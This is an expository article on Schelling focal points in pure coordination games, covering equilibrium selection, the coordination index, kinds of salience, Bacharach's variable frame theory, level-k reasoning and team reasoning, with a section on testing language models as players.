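# Schelling focal points and how language models choose when they are rewarded for matching another player

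## Coordination games and the idea of a focal point

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that players who cannot communicate tend to choose because it stands out to both of them. In the standard example, two players must each name a whole number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and both win a prize only if they name the same one. The prize is the same whichever number they match on. People still match in such games much more often than they would by chance, frequently on numbers such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He was mainly interested in bargaining and limited war, where two adversaries may have to find a limit that both will respect without negotiating it.

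Researchers have recently begun to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same games. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason. When a human commander, a group of drones and a planning program search for a missing person, they may have to converge on one location under time pressure. Software agents that run on different models may also face several equally good actions and succeed only if they all take the same one.

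### Many equilibria and no way to choose

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game broadly as any situation in which at least one agent can do as well as possible only by anticipating what others will do. The agents are called players. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action, which in a game with a single simultaneous move is just a choice from the list. A payoff is a number that represents how well an outcome suits a player. A small two-player game can be shown in a table, with one player's strategies as the rows, the other's as the columns, and the payoffs in the cells. The table for the number game has 100 rows and 100 columns, with a 1 in each of the 100 diagonal cells, where the numbers match, and a 0 in each of the other 9,900.

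In a coordination game, players do better when their choices fit together. The number game is a pure coordination game, meaning the players earn something only by matching, and every match pays both of them the same.

The usual tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Nash (1951) defined it in *Non-Cooperative Games* and proved that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each option. In the number game, if both players name 37, each wins the prize, and a player who alone switched to another number would lose it, so the pair is an equilibrium. The same holds for every other matching pair from 1 to 100. If one player names 37 and the other 50, either could win by switching to the other's number, so no mismatch is an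 equilibrium.

The concept therefore rules out 9,900 of the 10,000 possible pairs, but this does not help the players. Each player chooses a number, not a pair, and every number from 1 to 100 belongs to an equilibrium, so the advice to play one's part in an equilibrium rules out no choices. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

Nash called a game "solvable" only if players who choose strategies from different equilibria still end up in an equilibrium. The number game is not solvable, because it is an equilibrium for both players to choose 37 or for both to choose 50, but not for one to choose 37 and the other 50. One of Nash's own unsolvable examples is a coordination game with two options, in which each player gains 1 from a match and loses 10 from a mismatch. In another, the players prefer different equilibria, and he noted that "empirical tests show a tendency"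 toward one of them, though this tendency does not follow from his definitions.

Thinking harder about the other player does not obviously help. In Schelling's example, a couple lose each other in a department store. The husband cannot simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, and that depends on what she thinks he predicts about her. The chain of predictions has no natural end, and nothing in it favours one part of the store over another.

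Choosing at random does not help either. A player who picks one of the 100 numbers at random, with all equally likely, has a 1 in 100 chance of matching the partner, whatever the partner does. If both players do this, they are in equilibrium, because every choice is equally good against a partner who is equally likely to name any number. This is the only equilibrium that treats all the numbers alike, and it has the lowest expected payoff of any equilibrium. A theory based only on payoffs, and not on what the options are called, gives no grounds for recommending a different one.

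Schelling concluded that the theory of coordination games had to include labels, meaning the names, positions or descriptions of options, as distinct from their payoffs. Other branches of game theory had treated labels as irrelevant, sometimes by explicit assumption. He argued that players in a coordination game do use labels, and should, because they have no other way to do better than chance. He compared two games in which one person names a card from a deck of 52 and another tries to guess it. A random draw is ideal if the first person wants the guess to fail, since it holds the guesser to 1 chance in 52. But it makes cooperation impossible if the first person wants the guess to succeed, so the two must find a card that stands out to both of them.

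### Schelling's questions

To find out whether people could do this, Schelling put a series of puzzles to people he knew or taught. In the best known, the respondent has to meet somebody in New York City. The two have no prior understanding about where to meet and cannot communicate, but each knows that the other has the same instructions. More than half chose Grand Central Station, most naturally at the information booth, and almost everyone chose noon. The other questions were more abstract, and Schelling gave exact counts for most of them.

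| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99, 555 | 37 of 41 chose one of the first three; 7 came slightly ahead of 100 |
| Mark one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 chose the upper left; all but 3 of the others chose squares on the same diagonal |
| Write any positive number | two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name an amount of money | 12 of 41 wrote $1,000,000 |
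| Divide $100 into piles A and B | 36 of 41 split it evenly |
| Vote with the majority, after a first ballot that Robinson led by 29 votes to Jones's 28 | 20 of 22 chose Robinson |
| Find a partner somewhere on a map | 7 of 8 went to the bridge |

Schelling also tried the ballot question with Jones and Robinson tied at 28 votes each, expecting to show that a tie makes coordination hard. Instead, 16 of 18 respondents coordinated on Jones, apparently because his name came earlier in the list.

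Schelling thought the popular answers were both prominent and unique. When he varied the map, people chose the crossroads if there were many houses and only one crossroads, and most chose the house if there were many crossroads and only one house. Two people who both head for a house have only a one in three chance of meeting if there are three similar houses, even if a house is more striking than a crossroads.

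People also favour a unique answer in the number question. According to Schelling, most people asked to pick any positive number choose ones like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. When they are asked to pick the number others will pick, and everyone knows that everyone is trying to match, the most common choice is 1. Too many numbers are appealing for one to be the agreed favourite, but there is only one smallest positive number. The comparison separates what comes to mind from what a person chooses in order to match, a distinction that is important for what follows. Schelling described it only in general terms, without giving counts for the people who were free to pick anything.

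His evidence is only suggestive. He called his respondents an "unscientific sample", the groups were small (only eight people answered the map question), and he noted that the New York answers might partly reflect his being in New Haven, Connecticut. In a later interview with the economics writer Aaron Steelman, published as *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), he said that many of the respondents were students at Yale. He explained that most students in New England then attended men's or women's colleges, so couples often met in New York, and their trains all came into Grand Central. Students he asked in later decades almost never gave that answer. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) adds that the station might not work as a focal point even for New Yorkers, if they live in another part of the city or never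 use its trains.

The idea had come from a similar shared experience. Schelling told Steelman that he was driving across the country with two college friends when they lost one another in San Antonio. Afterwards, each of them separately worked out where they should meet if it happened again in another city. They wanted a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could point out, and that public transport would reach. All three chose the main post office. The town hall would also have met those conditions, but they had been collecting their letters from home at main post offices along the way.

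A focal point depends on who the players are and when they play, so it cannot be deduced from the rules of the game. Schelling compared trying to deduce it to trying to prove by formal logic that a joke must be funny. Finding a focal point requires testing people, and economists have since done this in controlled experiments with paid players.

### Measuring agreement

To compare one question with another, researchers need a measure of how far a group's choices coincide. The usual one is the coordination index, which Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, introduced. It is the probability that two players drawn at random from the group chose the same option. If n players choose among several options, and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

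CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The denominator counts the ways of drawing a first player and then a second. Each term in the numerator counts the draws in which both players chose option j.

If ten players choose among five options, their choices might split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The option with six supporters contributes 6 × 5 = 30 matching draws, the one with two contributes 2 × 1 = 2, and the rest contribute none, since a lone supporter has nobody to match. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible draws, so the index is 32/90, or 0.36.

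Whether 0.36 is high depends on the number of options. Players who choose at random match one time in five when there are five options, but half the time when there are two. The normalised coordination index corrects for this by multiplying the index by the number of options, which gives 1.78 in the example. Random choice averages 1 over many trials, however many options there are, and full agreement gives the number of options, here 5. A single trial can fall below 1. If the ten players had split evenly, two to each option, the normalised index would have been 0.56.

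Schelling's counts show why both versions of the index are useful. On heads or tails, 36 votes to 6 give an index of 0.75, so three pairs in four would have won the prize. Normalised, that is 1.5 out of a possible 2. On the grid of sixteen squares, 24 people chose the upper left corner, so the index is at least 0.34 and the normalised figure is at least 5.4. Pairs would have won less often on the grid than on heads or tails, but they beat chance by far more. A question such as "write any positive number" has no fixed number of options to multiply by, so only the plain index applies.

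Both indices measure only how concentrated the answers are, not which option the players chose or why. If everyone in one group chose heads and everyone in another chose tails, the two groups would get the same score, even though a player from the first would never match a player from the second. Similarly, ten people who all name 7 out of habit get the same score as ten people who all work out that the others will expect 7.

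### Language models as players

This last limitation is serious when the players are language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, usually with further training to follow instructions and answer questions. A user or experimenter gives it a text to respond to, called a prompt. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software normally draws from those probabilities at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. To set up a game between two copies of one model, an experimenter sends the prompt twice. The copies are identical programs, but they share no memory, and neither has access to the other's answer unless the experimenter includes it in the prompt. Experimenters can also repeat a question as often as they like and treat each answer as a separate player.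 Aharon and colleagues, for instance, collected 90 answers to each question, with the options in three different random orders.

Two copies of a model have more in common than two strangers from Connecticut who know the same railway station, because the copies share all their training. Suppose a model answers 42 seven times in ten when a prompt simply tells it to name a number from 1 to 100. This is its default answer, the one it tends to give when it has no reason to match anyone. Two copies will then both answer 42 in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of trials, whereas two random choices would match in 1 per cent. If the prompt also said "you win if the other player names the same number", a match rate of 49 per cent would look like skilful coordination, even though the copies match that often without being asked to. Different models can show a weaker version of this effect because they have learned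 from much of the same text.

The central question is therefore whether, when two models match, either of them took the other into account. A high coordination index cannot answer this. It is more informative to make the comparison Schelling described with numbers, giving the model the same options with and without a reason to match and checking whether its answers change. If they shift toward an option that a partner could also be expected to find, the instruction to match has had an effect that habit alone would not explain. If they don't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the default answer may also be the best choice for a player who has thought carefully about the partner. Telling these cases apart depends on what it means for an option to stand out, and on whether it does so before a player thinks about the partner or only afterwards.

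## Primary, secondary and higher-order salience

An option is salient if it stands out from the others. Mehta and colleagues distinguished three kinds of salience. An option has primary salience if it comes to a player's mind first when nothing depends on matching. It has secondary salience if a player expects it to have primary salience for the other player. It has Schelling salience if a rule of choice singles it out and that rule would produce a match if both players followed it. Janssen (1997) explains in *Focal Points* that a player looking for Schelling salience first considers the possible rules, then chooses the one most likely to produce a match if the other player uses it too.

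Someone who grows orchids may think of an orchid when asked to name any flower, but expect a stranger to think of a rose. For her, the orchid has primary salience and the rose has secondary salience.

These ideas go back to *Convention* (1969), a book by the philosopher David Lewis about how customs persist without anyone having agreed to them. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* quotes the passage in which Lewis describes a salient option as one that stands out by its "uniqueness in some conspicuous respect". Lewis offered several explanations of how such an option could lead two people to match. They might both tend to pick it when they have no better ground for choosing. Each might expect the other to have that tendency, and act on that. Or each might expect the other to expect this of them, and so on. Lewis thought a mixture of these was most likely.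 The expectations can be enough even without the tendency. For example, two people who both lean towards B will match on A if each believes that the other leans towards A.

### A worked example

Suppose people in a large group choose among three options, with no reason to match anyone. Their default choices split 40 per cent for A, 35 per cent for B and 25 per cent for C. Two people drawn at random from the group would match 34.5 per cent of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345). Random choice would give 33.3 per cent, so primary salience alone hardly helps them match.

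Now suppose that they win a prize for matching. A player who expects the partner to keep choosing by default expects to win 40 per cent of the time with A, 35 per cent with B and 25 per cent with C, and so chooses A. If both players reason this way, they always match, although each expected to match only 40 per cent of the time. Both were wrong about how the partner would choose, but A was still the best choice.

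Suppose also that A and B are the same type of thing and C is not. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, used such lists, including one of Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and the Chinese city of Tianjin. When participants could pick freely, 42 per cent chose Lincoln, 31 per cent Washington and 27 per cent Tianjin, which is close to the split in the example. The rule "choose the odd one out" selects C, the least popular default, and two players who follow it always match.

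The table gives the chance of a match for each pairing of these three ways of choosing.

| | Partner chooses freely | Partner chooses A, expecting default choices | Partner chooses C, the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses freely | 34.5% | 40% | 25% |
| Player chooses A, expecting default choices | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Player chooses C, the odd one out | 25% | 0% | 100% |

A could also have Schelling salience, because "choose the most popular option" would produce a match if both players followed it correctly. But A leads B by only five percentage points, so a player who has never seen the figures could easily believe that B is ahead. Hardly anyone would be mistaken about which option is the odd one out, which makes C the safer choice. Schelling had made the same point about numbers, where the smallest is easier to identify than the favourite. If A's lead were 50 points, choosing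 the most popular option would be much safer.

This list separates the three kinds of salience only because they lead to different patterns of choice. Other lists don't separate them. For example, Gneezy and Rottenstreich also paired Tianjin with two little-known presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce. Tianjin was both the odd one out and the most popular free choice, at 48 per cent, so a player trying to match might have chosen it for either reason.

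### What "higher-order" means

Writers on focal points use "higher-order" in more than one way. Lewis applied it to expectations. In his usage, my expectation of what you will do is first-order, and my expectation of what you expect me to do is higher-order. Gneezy and Rottenstreich apply it to salience, continuing the series that begins with primary and secondary salience. A player at the next order expects the partner to follow secondary salience and chooses accordingly.

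In the example, these further steps may make a player more confident, but they cannot change the choice from A to C. The best response to a partner who will choose A is to choose A, however many times the players repeat the reasoning. To arrive at C, players have to ask which rule would work for both of them, rather than what the partner is inclined to choose.

A broader definition covers this second kind of reasoning too: an option has higher-order salience if it stands out only once each player considers how the other is reasoning about the match. C qualifies because the fewest people chose it when there was nothing to match. Under this definition, Schelling salience is a kind of higher-order salience, though an option such as A in the example may have both Schelling salience and primary salience. Theorists disagree about whether a player has good reason to follow any of these kinds of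 salience.

### Precedent as a kind of salience

Lewis was more interested in coordination problems that the same community faces repeatedly than in puzzles that strangers face once. One of his examples came from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system at one time cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, each would find the line busy, and if both waited, they would stay disconnected. Everybody in town knew that the original caller called back, though the opposite arrangement would have worked equally well.

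People follow such a convention because it worked before. Lewis treated this precedent as one more way for an option to stand out, calling it "conspicuous uniqueness of an equilibrium because we reached it last time". Precedent can operate at each of the levels he described. People may tend to repeat what succeeded, or they may repeat it because they expect others to, whether or not anyone has that tendency.

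No situation is exactly like an earlier one, so people who follow precedent have to decide what would count as doing the same thing again. Suppose the original caller has always called back until today. The past calls fit the rule "the original caller calls back", but they fit equally well with "the original caller calls back until today, and from tomorrow the other person does". Sugden points out that this is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about all reasoning from past cases to future ones: any set of observations is consistent with countless regularities, most of them absurd. Lewis answered that people happen to notice mostly the same analogies, which they call natural, and ignore the rest. Precedent can guide people only because they share this habit, and Lewis did not claim that logic favours the natural analogies.

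Natural analogies can still differ between places. When two cars approach a crossroads, priority might go to the driver who will arrive first, the driver on the more important road, or the driver coming from the right. Sugden notes that each of these has been the convention somewhere, and that a visitor may find it surprisingly hard to work out which one applies. In *Salience as an emergent property*, Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui (2012) modelled how one kind of rule might prevail over time. People in the model choose actions that seem similar to those that succeeded in similar problems. If they perceive some similarities more reliably than others, conventions based on the reliable ones tend to emerge. At a crossroads, this would favour rules based on something both drivers can see at a glance.

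### What makes an option stand out

Precedent helps only when there is a history to draw on, so players who face a new set of options must find something in the options themselves. *On the Role of Non-equilibrium Focal Points as Coordination Devices* (Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, 2008) quotes Schelling's long, open-ended list of possible clues, which includes analogy, accidental arrangement, symmetry, geometry and what the players know about each other. Schelling added that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key".

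This is of little use to someone programming a machine to find a focal point. Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster (2000), in *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions*, wanted automated agents to coordinate without communicating, so they looked for criteria that would apply in any domain. They modelled the search in two ways, one using decision theory and the other using step-logic, a logic that represents reasoning as a process that takes time. Simulations on randomly generated problems suggested that focal points could be an effective rule of thumb for such agents. Aharon and colleagues take four principles from this work.

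| Principle | The option that stands out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | the only one with some property | the one red ball among balls of several other colours, none of them red |
| Uniqueness complement | the only one without some property | the one unframed picture among four framed ones |
| Centrality | the point around which the options are symmetric | the middle square of a three-by-three grid |
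| Extremeness | the one with the most or the least of something | the tallest of five towers |

The principles often overlap. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, 2000 is both the latest and the only one outside the run of consecutive years. The line between uniqueness and its complement depends on how a person describes the options. An unframed picture among framed ones can be described as the only one without a frame or the only one with bare edges. Extremeness usually leaves two candidates, the largest and the smallest.

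The four principles concern how the options in a list compare with one another, not how famous they are. A well-known option can be prominent in any list, so Gneezy and Rottenstreich separate prominence from distinctness. Lincoln and Washington are prominent but similar to each other, while Tianjin is less prominent but belongs to a different category. Prominence is likely to affect free choices, because famous things come to mind easily. Distinctness may have little effect until a player needs a rule that identifies exactly one option.

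An option can also stand out because of its payoff alone. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend gave students in Barcelona a large table with thirty equilibria, each worth 100 points to both players, and kept the labels as uninformative as they could. They lowered the payoff in one of these cells to 46, 87 or 99 points. The altered cell was no longer an equilibrium, because either player could get 100 by switching alone, but it was the only one of its kind. They argue that such a cell can attract players even though it pays less, and can also help them reach one of the few equilibria closely related to it. They compare it to a fountain in a large square on a rainy day. If one person heads for the fountain, the other does better to wait in a bar with a view of it, but without the fountain they might choose bars on opposite sides of the square.

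### Noticing a difference, and expecting the partner to notice it

The four principles do not determine which properties matter. The economist Michael Bacharach addressed this problem in his variable frame theory, published in 1993. A frame is the set of distinctions that a player notices, such as colour, shape or position. Players do not choose their frames, and they can base a choice only on distinctions they notice. A distinction's availability is the probability that a player notices it.

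Janssen explains the theory with ten wooden blocks, two yellow and eight red. One red block has a wavy grain, which people see only if they look carefully, and the other nine have a straight grain. Two players win a prize if they choose the same block. Everyone notices the colours, so colour has an availability of 1. Grain has an availability of v < 1.

A player who has noticed both colour and grain has five possible plans. Within each plan, the player has no reason to prefer one block to another, so must choose at random among the blocks the plan covers.

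| Plan | Blocks it covers | Chance of a match if both players follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Take any block | 10 | 10% |
| Take a straight-grained block | 9 | 11.1% |
| Take a red block | 8 | 12.5% |
| Take a yellow block | 2 | 50% |
| Take the wavy-grained block | 1 | 100% |

The wavy block is the obvious choice if the partner is certain to notice the grain, but a partner who has noticed only the colours will take one of the two yellow blocks. If everyone who notices the grain takes the wavy block, choosing it produces a match with probability v, the chance that the partner has noticed the grain. If everyone takes a yellow block instead, the chance of a match is 50 per cent. The wavy block is therefore better when v is 0.8, and the yellow blocks are better when v is 0.3.

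The break-even point is one half because there are two yellow blocks. With four yellow blocks, choosing by colour would produce a match only a quarter of the time, so the wavy block would be worth choosing whenever v was above 0.25. With a single yellow block, choosing by colour would guarantee a match, so nobody would have reason to use the grain. A rare property makes a better focal point than a common one, but only if the partner is likely enough to notice it.

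Bacharach also has to assume that players settle on the best equilibrium available to them. Suppose that v is 0.4 and that players who notice the grain habitually take the wavy block. If one of them switched to a yellow block, she would match only a partner who had missed the grain, and then only half the time, which gives her a 30 per cent chance overall. Staying with the wavy block gives her 40 per cent. The habit is therefore stable, even though they would each have a 50 per cent chance if they all took yellow blocks. Bacharach rules out this outcome with what he calls a principle of coordination, under which players choose an equilibrium that is better for them both, if there is one.

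The theory also explains why players sometimes fail to match. One player may notice the grain and take the wavy block while the other never sees it. Both may also notice it but disagree about how noticeable it is, so that a player who estimates v at 0.6 takes the wavy block and one who estimates it at 0.4 takes a yellow one. Janssen (1995) extended the analysis to options with any number of properties and showed that, apart from special cases, players who reason this way do better than those who ignore the labels and choose at random.

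Janssen also objects that, unless researchers measure availability separately from the choices it is meant to explain, they can account for almost any choice by supposing that the relevant property was, or was not, likely to come to mind. Bernasconi and Bacharach (1997) tried to meet this objection by estimating availabilities from earlier experiments.

### Symmetry, and options with no twin

The blocks also show why it is useful for an option to be the only one of its kind. Two options are twins for a player if swapping them would change nothing the player has noticed. For a player who has noticed only colour, the two yellow blocks are twins, and so are any two of the red ones. Any rule this player can state, such as "take a yellow block", applies equally to all the blocks in a set of twins, so it cannot pick out one of them. Once the player notices the grain, the wavy block has no twin,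 and a rule can pick it out.

Aharon and colleagues express this mathematically by calling a set of interchangeable options an orbit. An option that cannot be exchanged with any other forms an orbit of its own. In a row of five identical squares, seen by players who may be standing on opposite sides of it, the two end squares form one orbit, their two neighbours form another, and the middle square forms a third. A row of four has no middle square, and each orbit has two members, so the players can do no better than an even chance of matching. Centrality is a good guide when it leaves exactly one option, which happens here only when the number of squares is odd.

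With only two options, symmetry causes a further problem. Janssen recounts an example by the philosopher David Gauthier in which two people have to meet at one of two London stations, St Pancras or Marylebone. One is coming from Leicester, and more trains from there run to St Pancras, so that station is salient. Gauthier argued that each person really has two plans, to seek the salient station or to ignore salience and choose at random. If meeting is worth 5 to each person, each gets 5 when both seek salience and an average of 2.5 otherwise, so seeking salience is clearly best.

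The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that Gauthier had left out a plan. A person who can think of going to the salient station can also think of going to the one that is not salient. If both players do so, they meet at Marylebone and again get 5 each, so there are once more two equally good solutions. With a third station, the two plans would no longer be equivalent, because two stations would not be salient and players who each picked one of them would meet only half the time.

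Precedent has the same problem when there are only two options. If two players have just matched for the first time, they will match again if both repeat their choice, but also if both switch. With three options, repeating still guarantees a match, but switching does not, because each player has two other options to choose from. Precedent and distinctness can therefore each single out one option by logic alone when there are three or more. Between heads and tails, players need some further asymmetry, such as the fact that people usually say "heads" first.

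### When the players rank the options differently

Aharon and colleagues distinguish between having one option without a twin and having several. If there is only one, it can serve as the focal point even for players who would rank all the others differently. If there are several, the players must also agree on which of them stands out most. If one player ranks X above Y and the other ranks Y above X, each follows his own ranking and they fail to match.

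Players with identical rankings can also fail to match if the ranking contains a tie. Small random changes to the scores would break the tie, but they help only if they are the same for both players. Two copies of a language model draw their answers separately, so they can break the same tie differently.

Apart from ties, players often disagree because several clues compete. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend cite the economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, who asked whether an action that is red but not square is more focal than one that is square but not red. Each is unique in one respect, so players can't use uniqueness to choose between them.

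*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) includes a list on which two ways of choosing lead to different answers: Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Florida is probably the most famous, because it is a holiday destination and often appears in films and other media. People in Nottingham who had to match chose it most often. Ontario is the odd one out, a Canadian province among American states. A player who goes by fame will never match one who goes by category on this list, although either rule would work perfectly if both players used it. If 60 per cent of a group chose Florida and 40 per cent chose Ontario, two players drawn at random would match 52 per cent of the time.

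## Why a player would choose the salient option

Gilbert (1989) argued in *Rationality and Salience* that a rational player who wants to match another player has no reason to choose an option just because it stands out. The player must already expect the other to choose it, and that expectation needs its own reason.

In her example, a kidnapper holds two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a board with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. They go free if they press the same colour and die otherwise. Shortly before they must choose, both hear a radio report about a birthday party for the president at which everything is red. Red now stands out to both of them, and each knows that it stands out to the other.

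Sally knows she should press red if Joe will. To predict whether he will, she imagines his reasoning, but she finds only that he should press red if she will, so imagining it does not help her decide. Using probabilities does not help either. Red is her best bet if Joe is more likely to press it than any other colour, but she has no grounds for thinking he is. Schelling's couple in the department store faced the same endless chain of predictions, and a salient option does not end it.

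Gilbert assumes that the players reason perfectly, that each wants the best outcome for themselves, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. The players know nothing about how people usually behave. If Sally knew that people tend to press the salient button, she would have a good reason to press red. But something would have to explain that tendency, and Gilbert claims that reasoning alone could not have produced it. She also describes a case in which an option stands out for a reason that counts against it. If the radio had announced that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will do anything to avoid it, red would be the most conspicuous colour on the board and the worst one to press.

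The philosopher Jane Heal argued that both players have good reason to choose the salient option because it is the only way, or at least the most reliable way, to match. Gilbert replied that any colour works if both players press it. She agreed that if anything can help them it must be salience, but said it doesn't follow that salience does help. She found the same gap in Gauthier's proposal about the London stations, in which each traveller sees the choice as one between seeking salience and ignoring it. Each has reason to see it that way only if the other does, and neither can make the other do so.

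Gilbert accepted that people choose salient options and that doing so is useful. She suggested that people feel an impulse to choose whatever stands out and, knowing that others feel it too, have no reason to resist it. They may then mistake the impulse for a reason. She compared this to David Hume's view that people who are used to seeing one event follow another come to believe that the two are necessarily connected.

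### Levels of reasoning

Level-k theory and the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory avoid Gilbert's objection by dropping her premise that players believe their partner is as rational as they are. A level-0 player does not think about the partner at all. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0 and chooses the best response to the choices she expects. In level-k theory, a level-2 player assumes that the partner is at level 1, a level-3 player assumes level 2, and so on. The chain of predictions ends at level 0, because a level-0 player needs no reason for his choice.

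Cognitive hierarchy theory, which Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, set out, differs in what players above level 1 believe. They expect a mixture of all the levels below their own, in the right proportions. If f(h) is the actual share of players at level h, a player at level k believes that the share is

gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

for every level h below k, and zero for level k and above. Camerer and colleagues assume that the shares follow a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, in which τ is the average number of steps. An average of about 1.5 fitted data from many games. That puts 22 per cent of players at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2 and the rest higher.

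Gneezy and Rottenstreich's list of Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin shows how the levels work. Suppose that level-0 players choose as people did when they could pick freely, with 42 per cent for Lincoln, 31 per cent for Washington and 27 per cent for Tianjin. A level-1 player is most likely to match them by choosing Lincoln. A level-2 player expects every level-1 partner to choose Lincoln, and more level-0 partners to choose it than any other answer, so she chooses Lincoln too, as do players at all higher levels. Camerer and colleagues prove more generally that once players at one level choose a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, players at all higher levels choose it too. This is because players at the next level expect the same mixture of partners as before, plus some who play that strategy, and the strategy is a best response to both groups.

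If players reason an average of 1.5 steps, 78 per cent would choose Lincoln deliberately and the other 22 per cent by default. Two players drawn at random would match about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent if everyone chose by default. But this result depends entirely on how level-0 players choose.

| Level-0 choices (Lincoln / Washington / Tianjin) | Choice at level 1 and above | Chance of a match |
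|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33, at random | any of the three, at random | 33% |
| 42 / 31 / 27, as people picked | Lincoln | 77% |
| 36 / 37 / 27, if six people in a hundred moved to Washington | Washington | 75% |
| 25 / 25 / 50, if the odd one out came to mind first | Tianjin | 80% |

Camerer and colleagues assumed for convenience that level-0 players choose at random, and called this a "placeholder assumption". In a pure coordination game, this gives level-1 players no reason to prefer any option, and nobody does better than chance. To explain focal points, the theory has to assume that level-0 players follow primary salience. It then explains how a small lead in popularity can turn into near-unanimity, but it doesn't explain where the lead came from.

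A researcher who decides what level-0 players do after seeing the results could explain almost any choice. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior*, looked for a test that would not depend on the researcher's decision. If level-0 players respond only to labels, they should treat a list the same way whatever the payoffs are. The researchers used lists with one odd item, such as "love", "hate", "detest" and "dislike", in several games. In one game both players won by matching, and in another both won by differing. In a third, a seeker won by matching and a hider won by differing.

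Suppose that level 0 favours the odd item. Players who need to differ from each other avoid it at levels 1 and 3 and choose it at levels 2 and 4. Hiders avoid it at levels 1 and 2 and choose it at levels 3 and 4. Seekers choose it only at levels 1 and 4. So exactly one of the three roles chooses the odd item at each of levels 1 to 3, and all three choose it at level 4. Averaged over the roles, players should choose it at least a third of the time, however they are spread across the levels. The theory also implies that the frequency in each role should be the same for lists of four and eight items.

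The results, from 280 participants and 36 lists, did not confirm these predictions. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tested only level-k theory, but they point out that cognitive hierarchy theory needs an account of level 0 just as much. The economist Vincent Crawford has since responded to their criticism in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*.

Even if the theory describes people well, it answers Gilbert only by relying on mistaken beliefs. Every player above level 0 thinks that her partner has reasoned less than she has, so when two such players are paired, at least one of them is wrong. Gilbert had discussed a similar suggestion by Lewis, in which each player expects the others to choose the salient option "as a last resort" and so chooses it deliberately. She found it disturbing that everyone could be acting on reasons while believing that everyone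 else was acting on impulse. The mistake would be especially strange in a player who knew that the partner was an exact copy.

### Team reasoning

Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, describes two footballers on the same team who have no time to communicate. A can pass left or right, and B can run left or right. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11 per cent chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. The day before the match, their coach tells them both to go right. A replies that going right is good for him only if B does too, and that the coach has given B no more reason to go right than he has given A.

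Both players want the goal, so selfishness is not the problem. They are stuck because A asks "what should I do, given what I expect B to do?", and the answer can be either left or right. The coach answers the question "what should we do?", which has only one answer. A player who asks the coach's question and then does his own part in the answer is using team reasoning. David Hodgson noticed the difficulty in 1967, and Bacharach and Sugden later built theories of team reasoning on his insight.

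A pure coordination game can have a best rule for choosing even though it has no single best pair of choices. With the ten wooden blocks, for instance, "take the wavy-grained block" always produces a match if both players notice the grain. A team that could count on both noticing it would choose that rule, just as the footballers should choose right. In *A Theory of Focal Points* (Sugden, 1995), each player has a private description of the game, in which labels identify the options. A decision rule gives a choice for every description a player might have, and the players judge rules by a standard of collective rationality.

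On the list with Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, team reasoning can lead to a different choice from level-k reasoning. The team might consider these rules:

- "Name whichever comes to mind" produces a match 34.5 per cent of the time.
- "Name the most famous" does better, but players may disagree about fame. If each has a 75 per cent chance of settling on Lincoln and a 25 per cent chance of settling on Washington, they match 62.5 per cent of the time.
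- "Name the odd one out" always works if both players notice that Tianjin is not a president. If each has a 90 per cent chance of noticing, they match at least 81 per cent of the time.

With these figures, the team chooses Tianjin. Level-k players choose it only if it is the most common choice at level 0, and it was the least common when people picked freely. The two theories might agree on Lincoln if nearly everyone could tell which president was most famous, and both favour Tianjin when the presidents are Buchanan and Pierce.

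Success in the footballers' game is weak evidence of team reasoning, because a level-1 player would also go right without thinking about the team. If he thinks his teammate will run left or right at random, he expects a 5.5 per cent chance of scoring from right and 5 per cent from left. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed games in which the two explanations lead to different choices, and the results were inconsistent with players best-responding to random choice. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues had earlier compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory using lists of labels, including the one with Florida and Ontario.

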